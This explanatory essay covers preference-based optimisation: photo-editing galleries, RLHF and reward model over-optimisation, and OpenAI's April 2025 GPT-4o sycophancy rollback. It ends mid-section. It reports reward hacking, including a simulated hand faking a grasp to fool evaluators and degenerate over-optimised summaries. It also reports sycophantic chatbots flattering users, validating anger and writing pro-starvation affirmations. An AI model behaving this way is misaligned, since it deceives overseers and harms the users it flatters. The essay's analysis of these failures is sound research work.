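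The first rounds are inefficient because the program has no data about the user. Li and colleagues fill this gap with other people's preferences. Their method, Meta-PO, stores a separate model of g for each earlier user and weights these models equally when it generates the new user's first grid. It then checks each model against the new user's choices, giving more weight to models that would have predicted them and less to the others. The weight of all the earlier users' models shrinks as the session goes on, so the new user's own choices determine the later rounds.

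The 12 people who used the plain gallery supplied the stored models. Another 12 then worked towards the same four looks, and a third group of 12 worked towards four different ones, such as "vintage" and "pastel".

| Group | Satisfied within 15 rounds | Average rounds when satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No help from earlier users | 77% | 9.5 |
| Help, same looks | 97% | 5.9 |
| Help, different looks | 96% | 7.4 |

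The averages leave out the failures, most of which occurred in the group without help, so they probably understate the benefit. In a smaller test, people adjusted the lighting of a virtual living room. Four people without help needed 6.9 rounds on average, and six people with help needed 4.1 for the same looks and 5.3 for new ones.

A user with an unusual idea of "warm" may gain less than these figures suggest. All the participants in the main experiment were between 24 and 31, and the looks came from popular Instagram and TikTok filters, so their tastes were probably similar from the start. The button also records only that a user was content, so a newcomer may stop sooner because the pictures earlier users liked are good enough, even if a longer search would have found something better.

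### Scores or comparisons?

The program could ask the user to score each picture, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation would then work without a choice model. The researchers avoid this partly because people can't judge how good a picture is until they know what else the sliders can do. Koyama and Igarashi expect the score for a picture seen on its own to be "almost random". The user's scale may also drift during the session. An average picture might get a 7 if the first few were ugly, but a lower score ten minutes later.

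Scores are least useful near the end of the search. Koyama and colleagues point out that once all the pictures are good, they all get the top mark, so the program can't identify the best one. A score also adds only one piece of information per round, whereas picking a favourite from a grid shows that the user prefers it to several others.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Quantifying Aesthetic Form Preference And Design Generation* describes market surveys that ask people how "strong" or "sexy" a product looks, instead of how appealing it is overall. Even if everyone answers accurately, a designer still has to work out what shape would look stronger.

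Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways of asking. They wrote the paper in 2022 but published it only in 2026. The participants in their experiment could

- score one option at a time
- choose between two options
- score several options side by side
- rank several options without ties
- rank them with ties allowed
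- rank them with ties and also place them closer together or further apart, on a scale from terrible to excellent.

Half of the 360 participants adjusted the colours of photographs, and the other half improved automatic summaries of news articles. Each person used one of the six interfaces. The first four rounds showed a spread of settings, and after that the optimiser chose what to show. Participants could stop when they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

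People who scored one option at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two or scored several together. Choosing between two took the least time per round. When ranking with distances, people used the "I don't know" option less, and in the photograph task they scored higher on measures of how much they liked the results. Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances when the number of rounds is limited, and choosing between two when speed matters more.

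The case against single scores is stronger than the case for the recommended ranking. People who ranked with distances were no more satisfied than people who chose between two options. For the summaries, ranking with distances showed no statistically reliable advantage over the two simpler rankings. The measures of liking came partly from people's own ratings and partly from the optimiser's estimates, and such numbers are hard to compare across interfaces. The scoring interfaces also used a different optimiser from the others, although Ou and colleagues found in simulations that the optimisers performed about equally well.

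Scoring several options side by side took fewer rounds than scoring them one by one. This fits the idea that much of the trouble with scores comes from having nothing to compare a picture with. A program could therefore use scores if it showed the alternatives together, which is roughly what the recommended ranking does.

### Does the preference exist before the search?

All these methods assume that g stays the same while the program looks for it. But one participant in the gallery experiment reported choosing pictures "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning", and Ou and colleagues also warn that people may change their objective partway through. If the search creates the preference, no best setting existed when the search began.

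The participant who made this remark may have preferred soft shadows all along and only noticed it after seeing 100 pictures. In that case g was there from the start, and the participant merely learned to describe it. Or the participant may have had no view on shadows and formed one from the pictures. Repeating the first few questions at the end could help to tell these apart, since someone whose preference was there all along should give mostly the same answers. The gallery experiment didn't include this check.

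The crowd experiment offers some indirect evidence that the order of the questions matters little. Koyama and Igarashi ran the search on one photograph three times from different starting points, and the three versions became similar within four or five rounds. But each answer was the median of several workers' responses, and a worker who adjusts one slider for 5 cents has little time to develop a new taste compared with one person who looks at hundreds of versions.

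The program misinterprets a change of mind because its choice model treats contradictory answers as noise. Suppose the user picks high contrast over low contrast in round 2 and does the opposite in round 10. If those were the only two answers, the program would give both settings the same value, as if the user didn't care about contrast, even though the user had a definite preference each time.

Koyama and colleagues suggest letting users discard some or all of their earlier answers, or building a model that allows for preferences to change. Either would help someone who has moved from one clear preference to another, but not someone whose preference is determined by the pictures shown, because a different series would have led to a different favourite. In that case the user may still be happy with the result, but calling it the best setting would be misleading.

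Designers may not mind this, because they often begin with only a loose goal, which becomes clearer or changes as they explore. For them, a program that shows varied pictures early on is useful even if it never estimates g correctly. Borrowing from earlier users calls for caution, because a program that begins with their favourites may lead newcomers with loose goals to adopt them. In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, participants who had help reported being able to explore more than those who had none.

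There can also be several equally good answers. Koyama and Igarashi mention an online community for sharing sets of colours, where very different sets are about equally popular. A search that narrows in on one favourite hides the others, which the user might have liked to see before deciding.

### Who is designing?

The second objection is that answering questions isn't designing. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022), 40 novice designers worked on a hand that stretches to reach distant objects in virtual reality. They aimed to make reaching fast and accurate. Four settings controlled how the hand stretched and how the controller vibrated when the hand reached a target.

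Half of the designers had up to an hour to explore designs freely with sliders. The other half tested 40 designs that a Bayesian optimiser picked, reaching for 36 targets with each. They then chose three of those with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

| | Designers with sliders | Designers with the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot past the target | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time to reach a target | 1.12 s | 1.19 s (no significant difference) |
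| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Expressiveness score | 44.9 | 23.0 |
| Mental demand score | 14.9 | 8.4 |

The designers with sliders tried 271 designs on average, but the optimiser's 40 designs covered about one and a half times as much of the range of possible settings. Several of the designers with sliders admitted to spending most of their time on fine-tuning. The designers with the optimiser felt less in control and less like the owners of the result. One wanted to be able to "just tell the AI I don't like it", and two felt no responsibility for the outcome. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their final designs.

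Practice may explain some of the gain in accuracy, because the designers tested the final designs on themselves. By then, those with the optimiser had made 1,440 reaches in formal tests, and those with sliders had made about 450, plus an unknown number while trying things out. The long series of tests, which many found tedious, may also partly explain the loss of control.

In that experiment, the optimiser measured speed and accuracy, so the designers' opinions had no influence on what it tried next. In the photograph gallery, every step depends on what the user likes, which may preserve more of a sense of control. That control is still incomplete, because a user who wants the picture brighter has to wait for a brighter version to appear. The one participant in the gallery experiment who claimed expertise in photo editing asked for the ordinary sliders as well.

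Chan and colleagues propose four remedies. Designers could tell the optimiser which direction to explore, or it could run in the background and make suggestions only when they might help. It could also show whether it is refining a good design or trying something uncertain, and designers could choose which of these it does. Showing this would have helped the participants who thought the optimiser was "broken" when it suddenly proposed a worse design. In the example with two sliders, the program proposed a setting with a likely value of 0.10 when the user already had one worth 0.30. Asking the user about such a setting is often worthwhile, but it looks like a mistake to someone who expects steady progress.

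Koyama and Goto, in *BO as Assistant*, run the optimiser in the background. While the designer moves the sliders as usual, the program infers from the movements which settings they seem to prefer and displays a few suggestions at the side. The designer can blend a suggestion into the current design with a separate slider, or ignore it. If the designer's taste changes, the suggestions may get worse, but they don't interrupt the work.

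The drawback is that the program has to interpret behaviour instead of answers. A designer who drags the brightness past a good setting may dislike that setting or may just want to see what lies beyond it. Picking one of 25 pictures is much less ambiguous, so a program that never asks a question will probably need to watch for longer to learn as much. That is little trouble for an expert who already knows what most of the sliders do, but a novice with one holiday photograph may prefer to answer five questions.

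## Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip: training a model of human judgement

The photograph gallery can ask for its user's opinion at every step because five or ten rounds are usually enough, but reinforcement learning requires a reward for more attempts than anyone could watch. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to judge a small sample of a robot's movements and trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their answers. The reward model then scored everything the robot did. The same method has since become a standard way of training chatbots.

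### A backflip in 900 comparisons

The robot, called Hopper, is a single jointed leg in a physics simulator. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but a hand-written reward has to be a formula that uses numbers from the simulator, such as heights and speeds. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints one that took two hours to write. In words, it is

reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

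The formula rewards spinning, and rewards it more if the robot is high up, but it has no term for the landing. A robot trained on it learned to flip, though OpenAI calls the result a lot less elegant than the flip learned from human judgements.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. By then it had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. At 1.5 seconds per clip, the 900 pairs contained 45 minutes of footage, about 1% of the practice.

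The test against the formula wasn't quite fair, because the researchers gave the feedback and also judged which flip was more elegant. A third hour of work might also have improved the formula. So they also used tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the robot, and hired contractors to compare clips. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well on eight simulated tasks as robots that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The researchers had to black out the score on the screen, since a network could have learned to read it.

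Training on human judgement sometimes worked better than training on the official reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely receives any reward. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from.

### How the reward model learns

Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy controls the robot, and the program records what happens.
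2. The program cuts out pairs of clips and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the pairs that nobody can judge.
3. The program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts all the answers so far as well as possible.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.

The steps run at the same time, so the robot doesn't wait for human answers. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show random movements from before training, and the questions become less frequent as the robot improves.

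The reward model gives every moment a score, and a clip's total is the sum of its moments. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two totals into P(A beats B), the probability that the person will pick A. The loss measures how badly that prediction missed:

loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A beats B) + μ(B) ln P(B beats A)]

If the person picks A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are one half.

Suppose each clip has only three moments. The reward model scores the moments in clip A 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, for a total of 1.5, and those in clip B 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts a probability of 0.73 that the person will pick A. The last column of the table gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training changes the gap.

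| The person's answer | Loss | Effect on the gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | Widens it, with strength 0.27 |
| B is better | 1.31 | Narrows it, with strength 0.73 |
| Tie | 0.81 | Narrows it, with strength 0.23 |

A surprising answer therefore changes the network almost three times as much as an expected one. The answer doesn't show which moment of clip A was good, just as the result of a Go game doesn't show which move won it. But if the robot is upside down in mid-air in many of the winning clips, the network gradually gives moments like that a higher score.

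People also sometimes press the wrong key. If the gap is 6, the Bradley–Terry model gives the worse clip only a 0.25% chance of winning, so a single slip produces a loss of 6.0 and distorts the network. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives the worse clip at least a 5% chance of winning and reduces the loss from the same slip to about 3.0.

The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people gave them more consistently. Comparisons also worked better on the robot tasks when a program replaced the people and reported each clip's exact true reward. A reward model trained on these scores did much worse than one trained on comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the network struggled to predict them. On the Atari games, neither kind of answer was consistently better.

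### Choosing the next question

Most pairs of clips would teach the reward model little. To find the useful ones, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the same answers. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three predictions differed most. An example with invented figures shows how this works:

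| Pair of clips | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot upright, robot on its side | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.0003 |
| Two nearly identical hops | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| Half a flip, high jump | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.087 |

Each number is the predicted probability that the person will pick the first clip. The program selects the third pair for the person to compare. It skips the two hops because all three models give them nearly even odds, and a person would probably also find them about equally good. The existing answers don't settle whether half a flip is worth more than a high jump, so a new answer about the third pair would help.

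This program chooses its questions only to learn the criterion and leaves the search for better movements to reinforcement learning, whereas the Bayesian optimiser for photographs chose its questions to find a better picture. This way of choosing questions is crude, and on some tasks random questions worked better. For example, the three models may disagree about a clip because it is strange, and a strange clip may have little to do with the task. Christiano and colleagues suggest choosing questions by how much the answer is expected to help, but they didn't try this.

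### An endless rally and a false grasp

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same rally went on forever. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, presumably because the early clips showed an untrained agent that mostly missed the ball. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, where the model's scores were guesses. Collecting comparisons throughout training largely prevents this, because people see the new behaviour and can rate it lower.

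Asking people more questions doesn't help if they misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly predicted their approval. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Someone first had to notice that the hand wasn't grasping the object, and such errors are easier to notice with a simulated hand than in a long answer about tax law.

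### From robots to language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models already trained on large amounts of text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests, using 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The contractors preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In all three papers, the reward model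 scores a finished text as a whole instead of adding up scores for separate moments.

### Measuring the distance from the start

Hopper began with random movements, but a language model begins as a fluent writer, and training can ruin its fluency. Researchers therefore measure how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

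KL = average of ln(p(new) / p(old))

Here p(new) and p(old) are the probabilities that the new and the old policy give to an answer, and the average runs over answers written by the new policy. Suppose the old policy answers in plain prose 90% of the time and with a list 10% of the time, and training makes the two equally likely. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

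If nothing has changed, KL is 0. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for distance from the reward:

reward = r − β ln(p(new) / p(old))

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers and keeps them similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

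A programming mistake described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* shows that the reward and the penalty have different effects. The mistake reversed the signs of both. Reversing only the reward would usually have led to gibberish. Instead, the model still wrote natural language, but produced the worst output it could.

To test the effect of a weak penalty, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with different penalties and had people judge the summaries. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with more, and eventually people tended to dislike what the reward model scored highly. One summary, of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Others from the same policy had the same odd spelling and many ended with "pls halp", although they still gave the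 gist of the post.

That policy had a KL of about 250. Summaries were supposed to have fewer than 48 word pieces, so each piece was typically around 180 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one.

### The curves of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall more precisely in 2022, using a large "gold" model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on nine tenths of the labels. They optimised against the proxies using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

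They measured distance as d = √KL. For best-of-n, KL follows directly from n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), peaks at d = α/(2β), where β is a constant of the curve, not the strength of the penalty. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
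| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 10 answers gives most of the possible gain. Going from 147 answers to 60,000, about 400 times as many, loses a third of the possible gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve using data from up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still fitted up to 60,000.

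Reinforcement learning followed a different curve:

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or a KL of 7.4, where the gold score is 1.36. After the peak, the score falls more slowly than with best-of-n, reaching zero at 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice.

Best-of-n stays close to the original policy, while reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence from it to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect any score. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

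Gao and colleagues attribute α and β to different kinds of error. Noise in the proxy lowers α because part of every apparent gain isn't real. The fall after the peak, governed by β, comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding words after they stop helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a larger policy didn't reach its peak any sooner, though they tested only two sizes.

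In these experiments, the KL penalty also did no more than early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. The researchers warn that other settings might give a different result.

These curves are averages over many questions, and the results for a single question are far less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by the proxy's score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its gold score was much lower. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. Many people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is a questionable substitute for human judgement here.

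### What later work has changed

The rise and fall have also appeared in methods that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods well. The curve for best-of-n fits them about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

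A written rubric doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap model judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, 20 times as expensive, graded the model on separate questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Hiding a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raised the score, reduced that fall to 16 points.

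But a flawed proxy doesn't always produce this curve. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that true quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

No single distance from the starting policy is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training without any penalty for moving away from that policy. At similar values of KL, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely, while a smaller and a larger one didn't immediately collapse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a rule that the best KL distance also grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would only about double it. The predicted growth in quality held even when noise reversed a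 third of the labels, but all the labels came from a gold model, and nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training helps, as it did in Pong. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the newest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small, and the preferences again came from a gold model instead of people.

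The most surprising development is that a less accurate reward model can train a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of model judge on creative writing, one that reasons in writing before choosing between two stories and one that just chooses. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak. In one pairing, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge peaked at 961 Elo points. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training.

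The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. The gold evaluator was another language model, trained on Reddit votes, and a follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. But the result fits the earlier failures. A test on a fixed set of stories measures how often the judge is wrong about those stories, while a policy in training moves towards whatever stories the judge overrates.

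### Whose judgement, and under what conditions?

A reward model predicts the judgements its human raters would make under the conditions in which they gave their answers. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clips, and the contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips. This worked for running robots. In the puzzle game Q*bert, where a clip of under two seconds can be hard to follow, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level.

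The instructions researchers give contractors also change the criterion. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers told the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Human feedback then worked considerably better than simulated feedback based on the true reward, but the reward model learned the researchers' rule along with the contractors' own opinions.

In the 2019 work, the people hired to compare summaries liked those that copied sentences from the text, but the researchers thought the results were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and gave regular feedback. Their evaluators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This made the data more consistent by teaching the evaluators the researchers' own idea of a good summary.

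Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their model as aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", not to human values in general. They also found that contractors who had supplied no training data liked the model's answers about as much as those who had, so the reward model hadn't just learned the quirks of particular individuals. But the same company hired both groups of contractors, so we can infer little from their agreement about users with different views.

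A reward model that predicts people's judgements well can still be biased. When people had edited a summary to improve it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. But when the edit also made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. An optimiser can exploit this bias by writing longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the larger summarisation model's advantage over one trained by imitation.

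Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Its gold score measures only how well a proxy copies the judge. The robot hand would have received a high gold score if the gold model had learned from the same misled evaluators.

A reward model can be more reliable than the individuals who trained it, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of answers. On summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' larger model agreed with the combined verdict of several evaluators 80% of the time, compared with 75% for a single evaluator, though the margins of error overlap. Mistakes that everyone makes don't cancel out. Asking more people to watch the robot hand through the same camera would only have reinforced the reward model's error of treating the hand as if it were holding the object.

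## A chatbot's manner: user approval as the criterion

Paid evaluators judge what researchers show them, following the researchers' written instructions. A company with millions of users can instead record what its users click, how long they stay, and whether they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This data costs almost nothing and comes from people using the product for their own purposes, but someone still has to decide how to interpret it.

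### Forty-one shades of blue

Jamie Divine, a designer at Google, picked a toolbar blue that everyone on the team liked. A product manager then tested a greener shade, and users were more likely to click on it, according to a newspaper account quoted in *posts about Doug Bowman* on the Kottke blog. The executive Marissa Mayer settled on a shade halfway between the two, and later asked the team to test 41 gradations.

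This kind of experiment is called an A/B test. The company shows different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, a big enough difference in clicks can be attributed to the colour.

How big a lead must be to show that one shade is better depends on the size of the audience. Suppose 2% of people click regardless of the shade, and a million people see each one. The top shade of 41 equally good ones will then typically finish about 0.03 percentage points above the average by chance. With 10,000 people per shade, its lead would be about 0.3 points. A team therefore has to test the winner again on new users to know whether it is really better, and only a company with a huge audience can detect small improvements.

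Douglas Bowman, Google's first visual designer, resigned in March 2009. Bowman's farewell post, *Goodbye, Google* (Stopdesign, 2009), mentions the 41 shades and a recent demand to prove whether a border should be 3, 4 or 5 pixels wide. Bowman complained that data had become "a crutch for every decision" and kept the company from making daring ones. An A/B test can only compare existing designs, and a daring design may lose at first simply because users aren't used to it. But Bowman conceded that there was no sign in Google's finances or user numbers that it had done anything wrong.

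The case for testing is partly financial. Reisinger (2016), in *Google's Testing a Big, Small Tweak to Search Results*, quotes Dan Cobley, a former head of Google UK, on a test of the blue used in advertisements. Google showed each shade to 1% of users, and a slightly purpler blue got more clicks than a slightly greener one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google tests turning search results from blue to black* reports that Cobley put the gain at $200 million a year.

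Cobley also described the winning shades as the ones people "liked the most". That doesn't follow, because clicks on advertisements are a loose proxy for liking a colour, although they are very close to what Google's shareholders care about. In TechRadar's *The secrets of Google's design team*, Google's Irene Au sensibly says that data is most useful for refining an established concept and less useful for coming up with a new one.

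### The update of April 2025

OpenAI also uses A/B tests for changes to ChatGPT's personality. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, a description that also fits any optimiser with approval as its criterion.

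The model did worse than flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

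Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's manner:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model and form an impression, said that it "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

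OpenAI decided that the testers' unease didn't outweigh the users' approval, and later said this was "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

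The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. Good results were therefore likely whether the answers had become better or merely more pleasing. The testers were the only independent source of evidence, but like the designer who preferred 72 points, they couldn't explain their impression, so the test results outweighed it.

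### How one reward weakens another

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone touching that reward. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the candid answer 8 points and the flattering one 5. The approval reward gives them 4 and 9. If approval has weight w, then

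total reward = (1 − w) × primary + w × approval

Only the ratio of the two weights affects which answer ranks highest, so adding a second reward affects the ranking in the same way as reducing the weight on the first.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, like the one used to train summarisers, keeps the model from always giving the answer with the higher total reward. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty has a strength of 1, a fully trained model gives the flattering answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the candid answer's total reward minus the flattering answer's.

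| Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5% |
| 0.15 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 14% |
| 0.30 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 35% |
| 0.45 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 65% |

Suppose three changes each add 0.15 to the weight of approval. A team that tests them one at a time sees flattery rise by 9 percentage points each time, and may accept that in return for happier users. Together, the three changes raise flattery by 60 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes the changes one by one, so its account of the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is a best guess. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

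Users in the example give their approval scores as they read the answer. Someone who has just been told their plan is brilliant presses thumbs-up. Six months later, with their savings gone, they might rate the same answer very differently, but the score reflects only their first opinion. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

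### Do people prefer flattery?

The largest set of experiments on personal quarrels suggests that they do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models and found that, on average, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

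The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the experiment that compared styles of AI reply, they were also 13% more inclined to come back after an endorsing reply. People who chatted live with the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who had the critical one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Half of the people who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

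These experiments had no neutral chatbot. The critical one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). People may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being flattered. In the live chats, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

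In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot and said which one they would like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version more often cited its objective advice.

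Users can also prefer a less accurate chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, including the default, one instructed to be "objective" and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective version ended with 82% of its answers right, the default with 60% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%. But when 200 people each discussed political topics with one of the four versions, those given the objective version rated their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default. They also found it less respectful, even though it was instructed to be respectful.

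These people never saw the factual test, so they didn't knowingly choose errors over truth. The instructions changed the chatbot's warmth as well as its readiness to disagree, and a kinder version of the objective chatbot might have done better. In a second experiment, 198 people used the chatbots to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ noticeably between chatbots.

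### How much harm, and how much demand?

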